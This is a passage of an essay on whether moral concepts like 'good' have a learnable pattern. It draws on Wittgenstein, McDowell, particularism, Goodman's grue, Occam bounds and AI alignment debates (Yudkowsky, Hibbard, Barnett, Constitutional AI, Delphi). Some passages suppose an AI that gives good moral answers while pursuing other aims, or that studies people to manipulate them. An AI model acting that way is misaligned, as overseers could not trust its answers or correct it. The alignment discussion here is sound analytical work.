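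Wittgenstein thinks we would misdescribe how people use the word "game" if we listed all the features of games and defined a game as anything with enough of them. Nobody has drawn a boundary around the word, though anyone can draw one for a special purpose. If someone else drew a sharp boundary, he could not accept it as the one he had always had in mind, because he had none in mind. He compares defining words in ethics to making a sharp copy of a picture whose colours merge completely, where a circle would be as good a copy as a heart. He recommends asking how we learned a word like "good" and from what examples, and expects the answer to show that it has a family of meanings.

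One of Wittgenstein's examples closely resembles Yudkowsky's examples of wishes. Someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of dice, and excluded them, when making the request. Both writers would say no. But Yudkowsky thinks the person's values, which form a structure too large to write down, had already ruled out gambling. Wittgenstein denies that knowing what a game is means having an unstated definition.

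This matters for a learner because the definition of true error assumes that every object has a correct label. If nobody has drawn the boundary, a classifier can't put an object on the wrong side of it. The two writers disagree less about cases like Schiavo's, where Yudkowsky agrees that people still have reasoning to do. He describes "right" as a procedure for reaching answers, which might settle a case that nobody has considered yet.

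They also differ about teaching. Wittgenstein says that giving examples is no worse than giving a definition, since people can misunderstand definitions too. The teacher intends the pupil to take the examples in a particular way, and human pupils usually do.

### McDowell on virtue

John McDowell took up these ideas in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) to argue that nobody can codify what virtue requires. He says that however subtle a set of moral rules is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong, even to the person who wrote the rules and has not changed their mind. He credits Aristotle with the view that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part.

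McDowell's account of kindness gives a reason to expect this. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights. To act well, the kind person has to see that the rights matter more, and that takes a sense of fairness. Any virtue can conflict with any other in this way, so McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without the others. Yudkowsky makes a very similar claim, that the boundary of a valued concept depends on many values.

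McDowell then considers how anyone learns to apply such a concept. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add 2, gets everything right up to 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit both "add 2" and a rule that changes at 1000, just as the old-orchard fruit fit both "soft" and the switching rule. McDowell thinks we are justified in being confident that ordinary pupils will continue correctly. He thinks this confidence rests on shared interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what (in machine-learning terms, a shared inductive bias), not on a formula in the pupil's head.

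McDowell is struck by how little teaching a child needs. An adult tells the child what to do in a few situations and says something about why, and the child goes on to judge new ones. Many philosophers assume that the child must have worked out a general formula. McDowell replies that guessing the right formula from so few examples would be even more remarkable than learning to notice the right similarities. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's pessimism about machines, which may lack the shared background, but it also implies that a few examples can be enough for a learner that has it.

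McDowell's argument is compatible with a long program that reproduces a good person's verdicts. He allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why someone continues a number series as we expect. But he imagines a person who writes 1002 and 1004, feels that mere habit has taken over, and no longer sees them as going on in the same way. Predicting what someone will do is therefore different from explaining what makes it correct. Yudkowsky's finite message describes a person's judgements, and McDowell could accept that it exists while denying that it states what virtue requires.

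His comparison of moral judgement to perception is also compatible with morality having rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports the reply that people can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules.

### Dancy's particularism

Jonathan Dancy went further and defended particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles as "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. Dancy's main argument is that a fact can be a reason for an action in one situation, a reason against it in another, and no reason at all in a third. For example, the humor of a remark is often a reason to make it. That humor may count for nothing if the remark is also offensive, and for more than usual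 if the mood is too gloomy.

A simple rule can produce this kind of variation, which Dancy calls holism. The switching rule treats softness in opposite ways in the two orchards, yet it fits in a short sentence. Dancy's opponents, the generalists, make the same point using Kant, who arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only if the moral law permits it. Dancy replied that if holism is true, any principle that fits all the cases would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, a principle equating the two would not be an accident.

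Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists must deny that any finite statement gives the right verdict for every combination of reasons, which would rule out Yudkowsky's finite description of morality. Berker thinks this denial leaves particularists with no clear idea of what a reason is, because it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means if reasons don't combine in any regular way. Richard Holton has proposed a milder version of particularism, in which every moral truth has some principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

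Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue for a finite pattern from people's ability to judge new cases. They say nobody could do this reliably unless a limited number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Some particularists reply that even wise people may fail in utterly novel circumstances. If they are right, people's ability to judge new cases is weakest as evidence of a pattern in the cases that worry Yudkowsky.

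### Shapelessness

In 1981 McDowell raised the possibility that good things share no descriptive pattern. Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ in value without differing in some descriptive respect, a principle called supervenience. McDowell pointed out that this doesn't guarantee a descriptive way of grouping the good things together. If we listed good things in purely descriptive terms, someone who lacks the concept "good" might not see why they belong together, and so might be unable to continue the list, however long we made it. Simon Blackburn named this idea shapelessness.

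If value supervenes on description, meaning that situations with the same description always have the same value, then a list of the descriptions of every good situation would in principle be a classifier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides refuse to call such a list a moral principle, partly because it is "massively disjunctive" and explains nothing. For Yudkowsky's small black-and-white images, a full table of labels would take 2^65,536 bits. He believes that "good" has a description far shorter than any such table, but still far too long for anyone to put into words.

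Pekka Väyrynen distinguishes two versions of the thesis in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014). On the weaker version, the meaning of an evaluative word doesn't include a descriptive pattern, but research might still discover one, for example that all and only pleasant things are good. On the stronger version, no such pattern exists, whatever the word means. If the stronger version is true, a learner that works only with descriptive features has no pattern to find, and more examples would only fill in more of the table. If Yudkowsky is right, the pattern exists, and a learner with enough suitable data or the right inductive bias could find it.

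Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger version in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it, and the strongest claim Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it is true for all we know. He replies that it is also false for all we know. He also argues that if it is plausible for evaluative words, it is plausible for many others. There may be nothing outside the vocabulary of psychology that unites all cases of pain or belief, for instance, so shapelessness would not set "good" apart. The complexity of "good" would not establish shapelessness either, because a pattern too complex for anyone to express or even think would still be a pattern.

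## The reply that "good" has a pattern a learner can find

People learn words like "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, mostly in agreement with one another. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against the shapelessness thesis on the grounds that this would be impossible if right actions had no descriptive pattern. If their argument succeeds, a learner could in principle acquire "good" from examples, however hard the word is to define.

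### Learning from finitely many cases

The three philosophers start with the way our moral judgements change as we learn descriptive facts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think the action was wrong. Then we learn that it was necessary to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to our first view.

In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) sets out the rest of the argument before criticising it. Nobody can meet every right action while learning the word "right", but after enough examples a competent speaker can usually say whether it applies to a new case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the cases have something in common that the speaker has picked up. This common element may be enormously complex, and may be a list of alternatives. For example, if some games share one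 feature, others a second and the rest a third, then every game has at least one of the three.

They also appeal to what they regard as a platitude, that words apply to things because of how those things are. People who oppose contraception as unnatural, for example, have to explain why they don't object to glasses. If right actions had no descriptive pattern, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" so consistently.

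Learning theory supports part of this reply. If the labels of new cases had no connection with the labels already seen, no learner could do better than guess. So when people agree about new cases, something must connect those cases with the old ones. But it could be something about the people judging rather than the actions they judge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument needs premises about meaning or knowledge as well as the platitude. It suggests that Jackson, Pettit and Smith derive moral principles from the mere ability to use moral words, which is unlikely to persuade anyone already sympathetic to particularism.

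### Prototypes and exceptions

Jay Garfield objected that people could learn a common pattern only if it were fairly short and clear, and that nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that people often use patterns they can't state. Tsu answers that they then need to explain how anyone learns something so complex.

The Occam bound gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Suppose a child has heard verdicts on 5,000 randomly chosen cases and finds a rule that fits them all. The bound guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence, that the rule's true error is at most 10 per cent only if the rule takes no more than about 715 bits in a code the child had before hearing the verdicts. In plain text, 715 bits is about ninety characters, and a rule for "right" that most people would accept surely needs more. But a child who already cares about pain and fairness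 might have a short code for a rule that would fill volumes in English.

A different objection comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes, which Dancy cited in 1999. Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. On her account, people learn the properties of typical birds, and birds need not all share any interesting property. Tsu says the theory of a common pattern doesn't explain the difference in speed.

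For a learner, however, similarity to a prototype is also a pattern. For example, a concept might cover anything with at least three of five features. No single feature belongs to every instance, and an object with all five is more typical than one with only three. The rule still takes one short sentence to state, and it classifies all 32 possible combinations of the features. Real judgements of similarity draw on many more features, which people weigh in ways they can't report. That makes it hard to write down a rule for "kind", but it doesn't show that no program could follow one.

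John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests another option. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Knowing what "bird" means would then include knowing such generalisations and what defeats them. Mark Lance and Margaret Little apply a similar idea to morality. They say that lying is wrong in normal conditions, but that a game in which deception is part of the fun is not a normal condition for this purpose.

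Tsu thinks that anyone who allows such exceptions has conceded that "good" is shapeless, because no feature is then common to all the cases. But a set of generalisations with their exceptions is still a good classifier. Whether it is short enough to learn depends on how many exceptions it has and whether new kinds keep appearing.

The same goes for Tsu's example of jade. People use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure, chemistry and sometimes colour. Tsu calls "jadeite or nephrite" a trivial pattern and compares it to "stealing or killing", which nobody would say codifies morality. The complaint is fair if the goal is to explain why actions are wrong, but a learner only has to predict which stones people will call jade, and a list of two minerals is enough for that. Such a list is useful unless it is nearly as long as the list of cases.

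### A pattern that requires a shared outlook

McDowell's account of shared interests and feelings gives particularists a stronger answer. Tsu illustrates it with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man dances in a colourful costume for his even older parents. A foreigner could notice everything that several such dances have in common and still not know why people call them pious. The foreigner would be no better at recognising a pious act of a different kind.

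McNaughton and Rawling make a similar point about tin openers in *Naturalism and Normativity*. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics gives no reason to group them together. People group them easily because they know what tin openers are for.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept that people need the right outlook to notice a pattern and still hold that the pattern is there. Tsu replies that they have more to prove than McDowell, because they claim that right actions must share a pattern, while he claims only that they need not. If a shared outlook is enough to explain why people agree, the argument from learning doesn't establish a pattern in the actions.

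However, the outlook is itself a fact about people. "Would strike someone brought up in this community as pious" describes how certain people respond, and a learner with enough evidence about those people could predict their verdicts. McDowell would say that such a learner still might not understand what makes the verdicts correct, but accurate prediction would be much of what a machine needs to tell which outcomes people would call good. The particularists' answers are therefore a stronger objection to stating a rule than to learning one. They also suggest that the learner needs to study the community's books and conversations, which contain far more information about its outlook than a few thousand labels do.

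Tsu mentions that some psychological experiments suggest people have no clear moral concepts, only a mixed collection of dispositions to make incoherent judgements. If so, a learner could still imitate these judgements, inconsistencies included, but it would not have found a rule for "good".

### Hibbard's answer to Yudkowsky

Hibbard proposed to train machines to recognise happiness without defining it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he answers a book chapter in which Yudkowsky raised the smiley-face objection. He says Yudkowsky confuses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard regards reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and points out that Yudkowsky separates them too.

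Yudkowsky and Hibbard continued the argument in June 2006, in emails with the subject line *Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky maintained that the problem applied generally to learning from labels or rewards. He said one could always appeal to some other algorithm that "in some unspecified way, doesn't have a problem". Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on specific examples of primitive systems.

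Yudkowsky was right that the ambiguity is general, because any finite set of labels leaves many consistent classifiers, whatever the algorithm. But which of them a particular system will learn depends on its inductive bias and on what else it has learned, and the failures of early neural networks are weak evidence about later systems. Hibbard predicted that machines would recognise human expressions better than people do by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, and that forecast looks much more plausible now than it did in 2006.

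Hibbard had already amended his plan in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a machine might then mass-produce objects that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. His objection concerns what happens when a powerful machine searches for whatever its classifier scores most highly, so better recognition of ordinary smiles wouldn't answer it.

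### "Simple little words"

*Magical Categories* takes its title from Yudkowsky's name for the mistake of expecting "simple little words" like "good" to supply everything an AI needs. To show how naive this is, he imagined someone trying to build a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. He wrote that people in the 1950s had believed AI might be that easy, but it turned out not to be.

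In 2024 a reader of the essay remarked that it had since become that easy. Language models trained on records of games can play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now evaluates positions with a neural network. This reader thought the change didn't affect the essay's main argument. A second reader disagreed and said that the simple little words do work. The second reader bet that a language model would not count a molecular smiley face as what people want, then asked one and won the bet. This reader thought that counting possible concepts had misled Yudkowsky, because the inductive biases of neural networks turned out to be far better than the count suggested.

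The chess example only partly supports the second reader. The strongest programs combine neural networks with a search through possible moves, though a network can do a lot on its own. Without any search, one of the networks in AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at Go, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength. But the rules of chess and Go define winning exactly, so a computer can label as many finished games as anyone likes. Success at these games shows that a network can learn complicated judgements that serve a simple goal, whereas "good" is supposed to be hard to state.

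The smiley-face question is closer to the original argument, but it is a single question, and Yudkowsky's example had been online for sixteen years when the reader asked it, so a language model could have learned the answer from the essay. Another participant objected that a system trained to produce answers that human raters like would give the right answer whatever it was aiming at. Others replied that this assumes the system is trying to get high ratings, and that training by reward doesn't necessarily produce a system with that aim.

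### A function that people can consult

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) gives the fullest case against Yudkowsky's pessimism. Barnett agrees that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He says they did expect trouble with what they called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from worthless ones.

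A machine could understand human values and still be no help with this, because it might lie or say nothing. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does help. People can ask it whether an outcome is good, and he thinks its answers are about as reliable as an average person's. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. Instructions can go wrong because they don't say what the person giving them wants, or because whoever receives them doesn't want to obey. Barnett claims that MIRI expected both problems to be hard, and that the first has turned out to be easier.

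Barnett supports this with MIRI's own writings. In 2016 MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doesn't expect near-future systems to fail badly at such a task.

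One could reply that a safe function would have to be much better than an ordinary person's judgement. Barnett thinks this reply changes the standard. The finite message in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the judgements that "you would make", so he takes the original problem to be reproducing the judgements already in someone's head.

Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values shows only that people should have machines learn them instead of writing them out by hand. MIRI seems to have already accepted this, judging by a passage he quotes from its 2017 research agenda. The passage says that programming a computer directly to identify cats is implausibly difficult, but that a system could learn to identify them from examples, and that machines might learn human intentions in the same way. Barnett's evidence about timing is stronger. He quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues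 as admitting that neither of them had expected language ability like GPT-4's so early, before AI could match people at general science. Barnett offers his own impressions of the quality of GPT-4's moral judgement and a willingness to bet on it, but no measurements.

### Which classifier a system would pursue

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He distinguished what a machine predicts from what it prefers, and did so again in his 2024 note. He said improving its predictions is straightforward in theory, but putting even one bit into its preferences would be difficult, and human values take many more bits.

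Another commenter tried to put Barnett's answer in the same terms. If a language model already contains roughly the right judgements, the message can be short, because a line of code can tell the machine to ask the model what is good. "Good" then has low conditional complexity given the model. Someone objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would lack context and couldn't keep up, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge.

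Both sides seem partly right. The short instruction removes the need to write out a definition, but it helps only if the machine's choices depend on the answer. A system could answer moral questions very well and still choose its actions by some other criterion, and testing only its answers would not reveal this.

*Magical Categories* says that the real problem is one of communication, but learning also mattered to the plan it attacks. If Hibbard's early machines learned the wrong category, the later ones would pursue it, even if they were clever enough to know what he had meant. So it matters for a plan like this that systems well short of superintelligence have learned so much about what people call good. That is evidence against the 2008 essay's pessimism about what a machine can learn in its "childhood", though these systems learned from vast amounts of text as well as from labelled examples.

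One participant also asked what evidence could show that a language model only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another said that current models do care about people's preferences, but that it's unclear whether more powerful ones would do so robustly. This participant would be more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, build models that nobody could persuade to ignore their safeguards.

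Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "human values", which can mean what people say when asked, or what they would conclude if they knew all the facts and had a very long time to reflect. Barnett's evidence concerns what people say. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that a hostile machine would have no reason to learn what they would conclude on reflection. He argued that it would study people in order to influence them, and would only need to know what they can be brought to believe, honestly or not. A language model does have a reason to learn about ethics, because the text it has to predict contains a lot of moral argument. But nobody has yet carried out the long reflection, so there are no labels to check a model's answer against.

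### How much written principles can do

Several experiments bear on how far words can convey moral judgements or preferences. An early one is *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), by Kundu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model, instead of human raters, compare possible answers using written principles, and then trained a chatbot on the results. When they used a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", the largest models generalised from it well enough to produce harmless assistants that expressed no particular interest in power. Longer lists of principles still gave better control over specific kinds of harm.

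So a principle of about six words was enough to have a large effect, but it didn't define "best" or "humanity". The model that applied it had already learned from human writing what people usually mean by such words, so the experiment shows that a short phrase can point to a category for a model that has already learned it. The experiment tested what the chatbots said, which leaves open how they would act with real power.

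Liwei Jiang and colleagues took the opposite approach and taught moral judgements by example. They made their system, Delphi, by training a language model further on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, and described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Human raters accepted up to 92.1 per cent of the verdicts from the first version, released in 2021, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, an earlier language model without this training. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

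These reversals resemble the ones in the promise example, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith could cite them as evidence that the verdicts follow a learnable pattern. They don't show that the pattern is short. Delphi has about 11 billion parameters, which take far more bits to write down than 1.7 million yes/no answers. The pattern also isn't exactly "good", because Delphi predicts the judgements of participants in the United States. Jiang and colleagues report that it has limited awareness of other cultures and reproduces common prejudices. Users also found that an early version gave a favourable verdict on genocide "if it makes everybody happy". A few reassuring words influenced the verdict more than the act did, so a model can have a high average score and still make very bad mistakes.

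*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), examines how much of a set of preferences a short list of principles can capture. The data are pairs of texts, each marked with the one a person or a model preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each remaining principle predicts the data. Finally, a language model given only the resulting short list tries to reconstruct the original choices.

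This method is close to minimum description length, with the principles as the rule and the wrongly reconstructed choices as the exceptions, except that nobody counts the bits in the language model. Findeis and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known principles and on real preferences between chatbot answers. A list that reconstructs the choices well shows that a few sentences can capture much of what separates those answers for a reader that knows the language. But many such preferences concern length, tone or helpfulness, so a list that predicts them could contain very little about what is good.

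Other research from 2025 shows why agreement with people needs careful testing. Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. This is evidence that a model can express considerations that people recognise as good. But in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models' verdicts could depend on the wording of the question. They first compared several models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas, and the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did. In a second study, most models also leaned towards answering "no". As a result, models could give opposite advice about the same case depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining, while the human participants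 did not. A classifier for "good" should give an action the same label however someone describes it.

AI companies have meanwhile come to rely less on complete instructions. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which revises its public description of how its models should behave. The new version organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and care, and drops much of the earlier detail about style. It keeps firm limits and human oversight, but OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. This fits Barnett's view that a model can supply much of what a short text leaves unsaid. It also fits McDowell's view that rules are not enough without a reader who understands their point, and OpenAI says it is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

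## Complexity depends on the language of description

The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. The grower has so far described each fruit by its orchard, softness, colour and size. Suppose a neighbour sorts the same fruit but has no word for "soft" and instead uses "hoft", which applies to soft fruit from the old orchard and hard fruit from the new one.

The neighbour's four features distinguish the same sixteen kinds of fruit, since anyone who knows a fruit's orchard and whether it is hoft can work out whether it is soft. The test results are the same too, because fruit from the old orchard is ripe exactly when it is hoft. Only the descriptions of the two rules change:

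| Rule | In the grower's words | In the neighbour's words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | "soft" (5 bits) | "hoft if from the old orchard, not hoft if from the new" (17 bits) |
| Switching rule | "soft if from the old orchard, hard if from the new" (17 bits) | "hoft" (5 bits) |

Every conclusion that depended on length also changes. For a random sample of 200 fruits from the old orchard, the Occam bound gave the grower error limits of 4.0 per cent for the ordinary rule and 8.2 per cent for the switching rule. The neighbour's limits are reversed, with 4.0 per cent for the switching rule and 8.2 per cent for the ordinary rule. Both pairs of limits are valid because the grower and the neighbour each fixed a code in advance. If the neighbour splits the prior probability equally between the one-feature rules and the full set of 65,536 rules, the switching rule starts out over 6,500 times as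 probable as the ordinary one.

### Green and grue

The switching rule is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after that time will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

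Rudolf Carnap replied in 1947 that "grue" is unsuitable for predictions because its definition mentions a particular time. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before that time and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before the time, bleen if not", so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. The neighbour could make the same complaint about "soft". The two languages are symmetrical, so we can't choose between them by their form.

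Goodman's own answer was to look at how people have used the words. They have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. If two conflicting hypotheses fit past observations equally well, Goodman chooses the one with the better entrenched words. A new word can also inherit entrenchment from an older one.

On this account the grower is right to prefer "soft", but a community that had always made its predictions with "hoft" would be right to prefer "hoft". Entrenchment therefore describes which words people rely on, but does not show that predictions made with those words will continue to be correct. It also gives little help to a machine that has made no predictions, unless its designers or its earlier training supply the vocabulary.

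Harman and Kulkarni (2003), in *Inductive Simplicity and the Matrix*, point out that anyone can abbreviate any rule to a single symbol. If a learner allowed this, all rules would be equally simple, so a learner that prefers short rules has to restrict the notation. But the restriction can't be permanent, because scientists keep introducing useful concepts. For example, in a language that allows only polynomials, a rule that uses a sine would be infinitely long.

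Harman and Kulkarni suggest measuring the VC dimension of a class of rules instead, and Sterkenburg and colleagues also regard capacity as the more robust notion. But the VC dimension doesn't determine which class to start with. The neighbour's ten one-feature rules include the switching rule and leave out the ordinary one, yet they have a VC dimension of three, the same as the grower's.

### The invariance theorem

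Kolmogorov complexity may seem to avoid the problem, because a general programming language can define "soft", "hoft" or any other computable feature. A language that can express every possible computation is called universal. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A.

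The proof uses a translator. Since A is universal, someone can write a program in A that reads any program written in B and runs it. Putting this translator in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the same bound with A and B swapped, and c is the length of the longer translator. This length doesn't depend on x, because the same translator works for every program.

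For very long descriptions, this makes the choice of language unimportant. If c is 1,000 and one rule takes a million bits in A while another takes two million, the first is also shorter in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity says that such results partly answer the charge of language relativity, since some measures become independent of the language in the limit.

However, the theorem sets no upper limit on c. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the theorem allows B to reverse the order of any two rules whose lengths in A differ by less than 1,000 bits. For example, B can represent any one rule that needs about 1,000 bits in A by the single bit 0, and write every other program as a 1 followed by an A program. B is still universal, and every other rule is at most one bit longer than in A, but the chosen rule is now the shortest of all. The translator from B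 to A takes about 1,000 bits because it has to contain that rule.

The grower's two rules differ by only 12 bits, so the theorem doesn't determine which is simpler. With 1,000 examples, an extra 1,000 bits adds 69 percentage points to the Occam bound, which is enough to make any guarantee useless. With a million examples, it adds only 0.07 percentage points. The language therefore matters most when data are scarce, which is also when a learner most needs help choosing.

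Calling a language like B contrived usually means that it would take a long time to explain in the language we already use. Someone who had started with B could say the same about A, so this objection does not favor A over B. Keinath-Esmail and Louis mention a further difficulty that Neth raised in 2023. The theorem concerns the true shortest programs, but practical predictions require a computable approximation, so no one can use the ideal method for which the theorem limits the effect of the language.

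Li and colleagues describe their version of the Occam theorem as representation-independent because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, but the constant remains.

### What this does to Occam's razor

Herrmann's second argument in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* is that simplicity depends on the language of description. An Occam algorithm considers only rules with short descriptions, and a different encoding could give it an entirely different set of rules to consider. He concluded that the theorems can't justify a preference for simple rules without an objective definition of simplicity. Domingos had made a similar point in 1999. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite both and add that describing a family of functions by a particular set of parameters is also a choice of encoding. They treat the choice of language as part of the learner's inductive bias, so anyone who attributes a learner's success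 to a preference for simple rules also has to explain why that language suited the problem.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that simplicity depends on the representation but deny that this is a defect, because whether a learner can succeed at all also depends on the representation. Their example concerns rules made from yes/no features. Such a rule might classify a fruit as ripe if it meets every condition on at least one of three lists: "soft and brown", "large and from the old orchard" or "hard and small". Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is as hard as a well-known colouring problem that computer scientists regard as intractable.

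Every such rule can also be written as a series of tests that a fruit must pass, each with up to three alternatives, such as "soft or large or hard". A learner can easily find a consistent rule in this form by deleting tests the way Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm deletes conditions. With 20 features, it has only about 10,000 tests to check. The second form can express everything the first can and more, so a richer language may be easier to search.

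This is a good reason to care about a learner's language, and it explains why a theory of efficient learning has to include representation. But it doesn't answer Herrmann's question, because the grower and the neighbour find it equally easy to search for a one-feature rule and still disagree about the new orchard.

### The language people use

If the language is part of the inductive bias, psychologists can try to find out which language people use. Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* measures a concept's complexity by counting how many times features are mentioned in its shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not". The switching rule has a length of four because its shortest formula, "soft and old-orchard, or hard and new-orchard", mentions features four times.

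Feldman's starting point was a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. With three yes/no features, there are eight kinds of object, and every concept that covers exactly four of them belongs to one of six types. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and type VI hardest. In terms of fruit, the types look like this:

| Type | A ripeness rule of this type | Feldman's length |
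|---|---|---|
| I | soft | 1 |
| II | soft if from the old orchard, hard if from the new | 4 |
| III | soft if from the old orchard, brown if from the new | 6 |
| IV | at least two of soft, brown and old-orchard | 6 |
| V | soft, but hard for brown fruit from the new orchard | 6 |
| VI | an odd number of soft, brown and old-orchard | 10 |

Feldman extended the test to 41 types of concept in six families, with three or four features and two to four objects in the smaller group. The 215 participants looked at drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. They first saw every possible amoeba on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of a "species" in the upper half and non-members in the lower half. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and said which were members.

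The proportion of correct answers fell as the formulas grew longer. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation between concepts. Within single families, length explained between 37 and 98 per cent of the variation, but two of the families contain only three types each, so a close fit there would mean little.

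The advantage for smaller groups may also explain an old finding that people learn "and" concepts more easily than "or" concepts. "Soft and brown" picks out one of four combinations and "soft or brown" picks out three, so both split the combinations into a group of one and a group of three, but with the labels reversed.

These results suggest that the participants described the amoebas by their visible features and had no basic operation for "exactly one of" readily available. If "hoft" were as natural a feature as "soft", people should find type II as easy as type I. If they had such an operation, the type VI rule would shrink from ten mentions to three and become shorter than the type III rule.

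However, length matches difficulty less closely than it appears to. Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods, and some of his formulas are longer than necessary. The type III rule, "soft and old-orchard, or brown and new-orchard", mentions only four features, the same number as the type II rule, which people found easier. The order of difficulty of the six types also changes outside the standard experiment, in which adults classify objects with easily distinguishable features such as size and shape.

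In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman tested minimum description length on continuous features. Fourteen people played a video game in which they had to tell allied spaceships from enemy ones by the height of a tube and the radius of a pod. Fass and Feldman divided the range of possible ships into a four-by-four grid and assigned four of the squares to one side. Each participant played twelve five-minute games, each with a different arrangement of squares.

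The language used to measure the arrangements describes them with rectangles. Each rectangle is identified by its size, which is one of ten, and then its position. A two-by-two block has nine possible positions, so identifying one takes log₂(10 × 9), or about 6.5 bits. As in other two-part codes, a description could use a larger rectangle and then specify which part of it to include. The descriptions of the twelve arrangements ranged from 6.3 to 26.9 bits.

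Participants were worse at telling the two sides apart when the description was longer, and description length explained 38 per cent of the variation across the 168 games. Fass and Feldman also predicted each answer from the best description at that point in the game. The correlation between these predictions and people's choices ranged from 0.51 for one arrangement to 0.05 for the most complex. They concluded that people probably minimise some form of complexity, but in a "cognitive code" that researchers have yet to discover.

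Fass and Feldman note that the choice of language has an important effect on description length. In their code, a row of four squares takes 6.3 bits, but a diagonal arrangement takes about 25, because the language contains only upright rectangles. A language whose basic features were the sum and difference of the two measurements would give the diagonal a short description.

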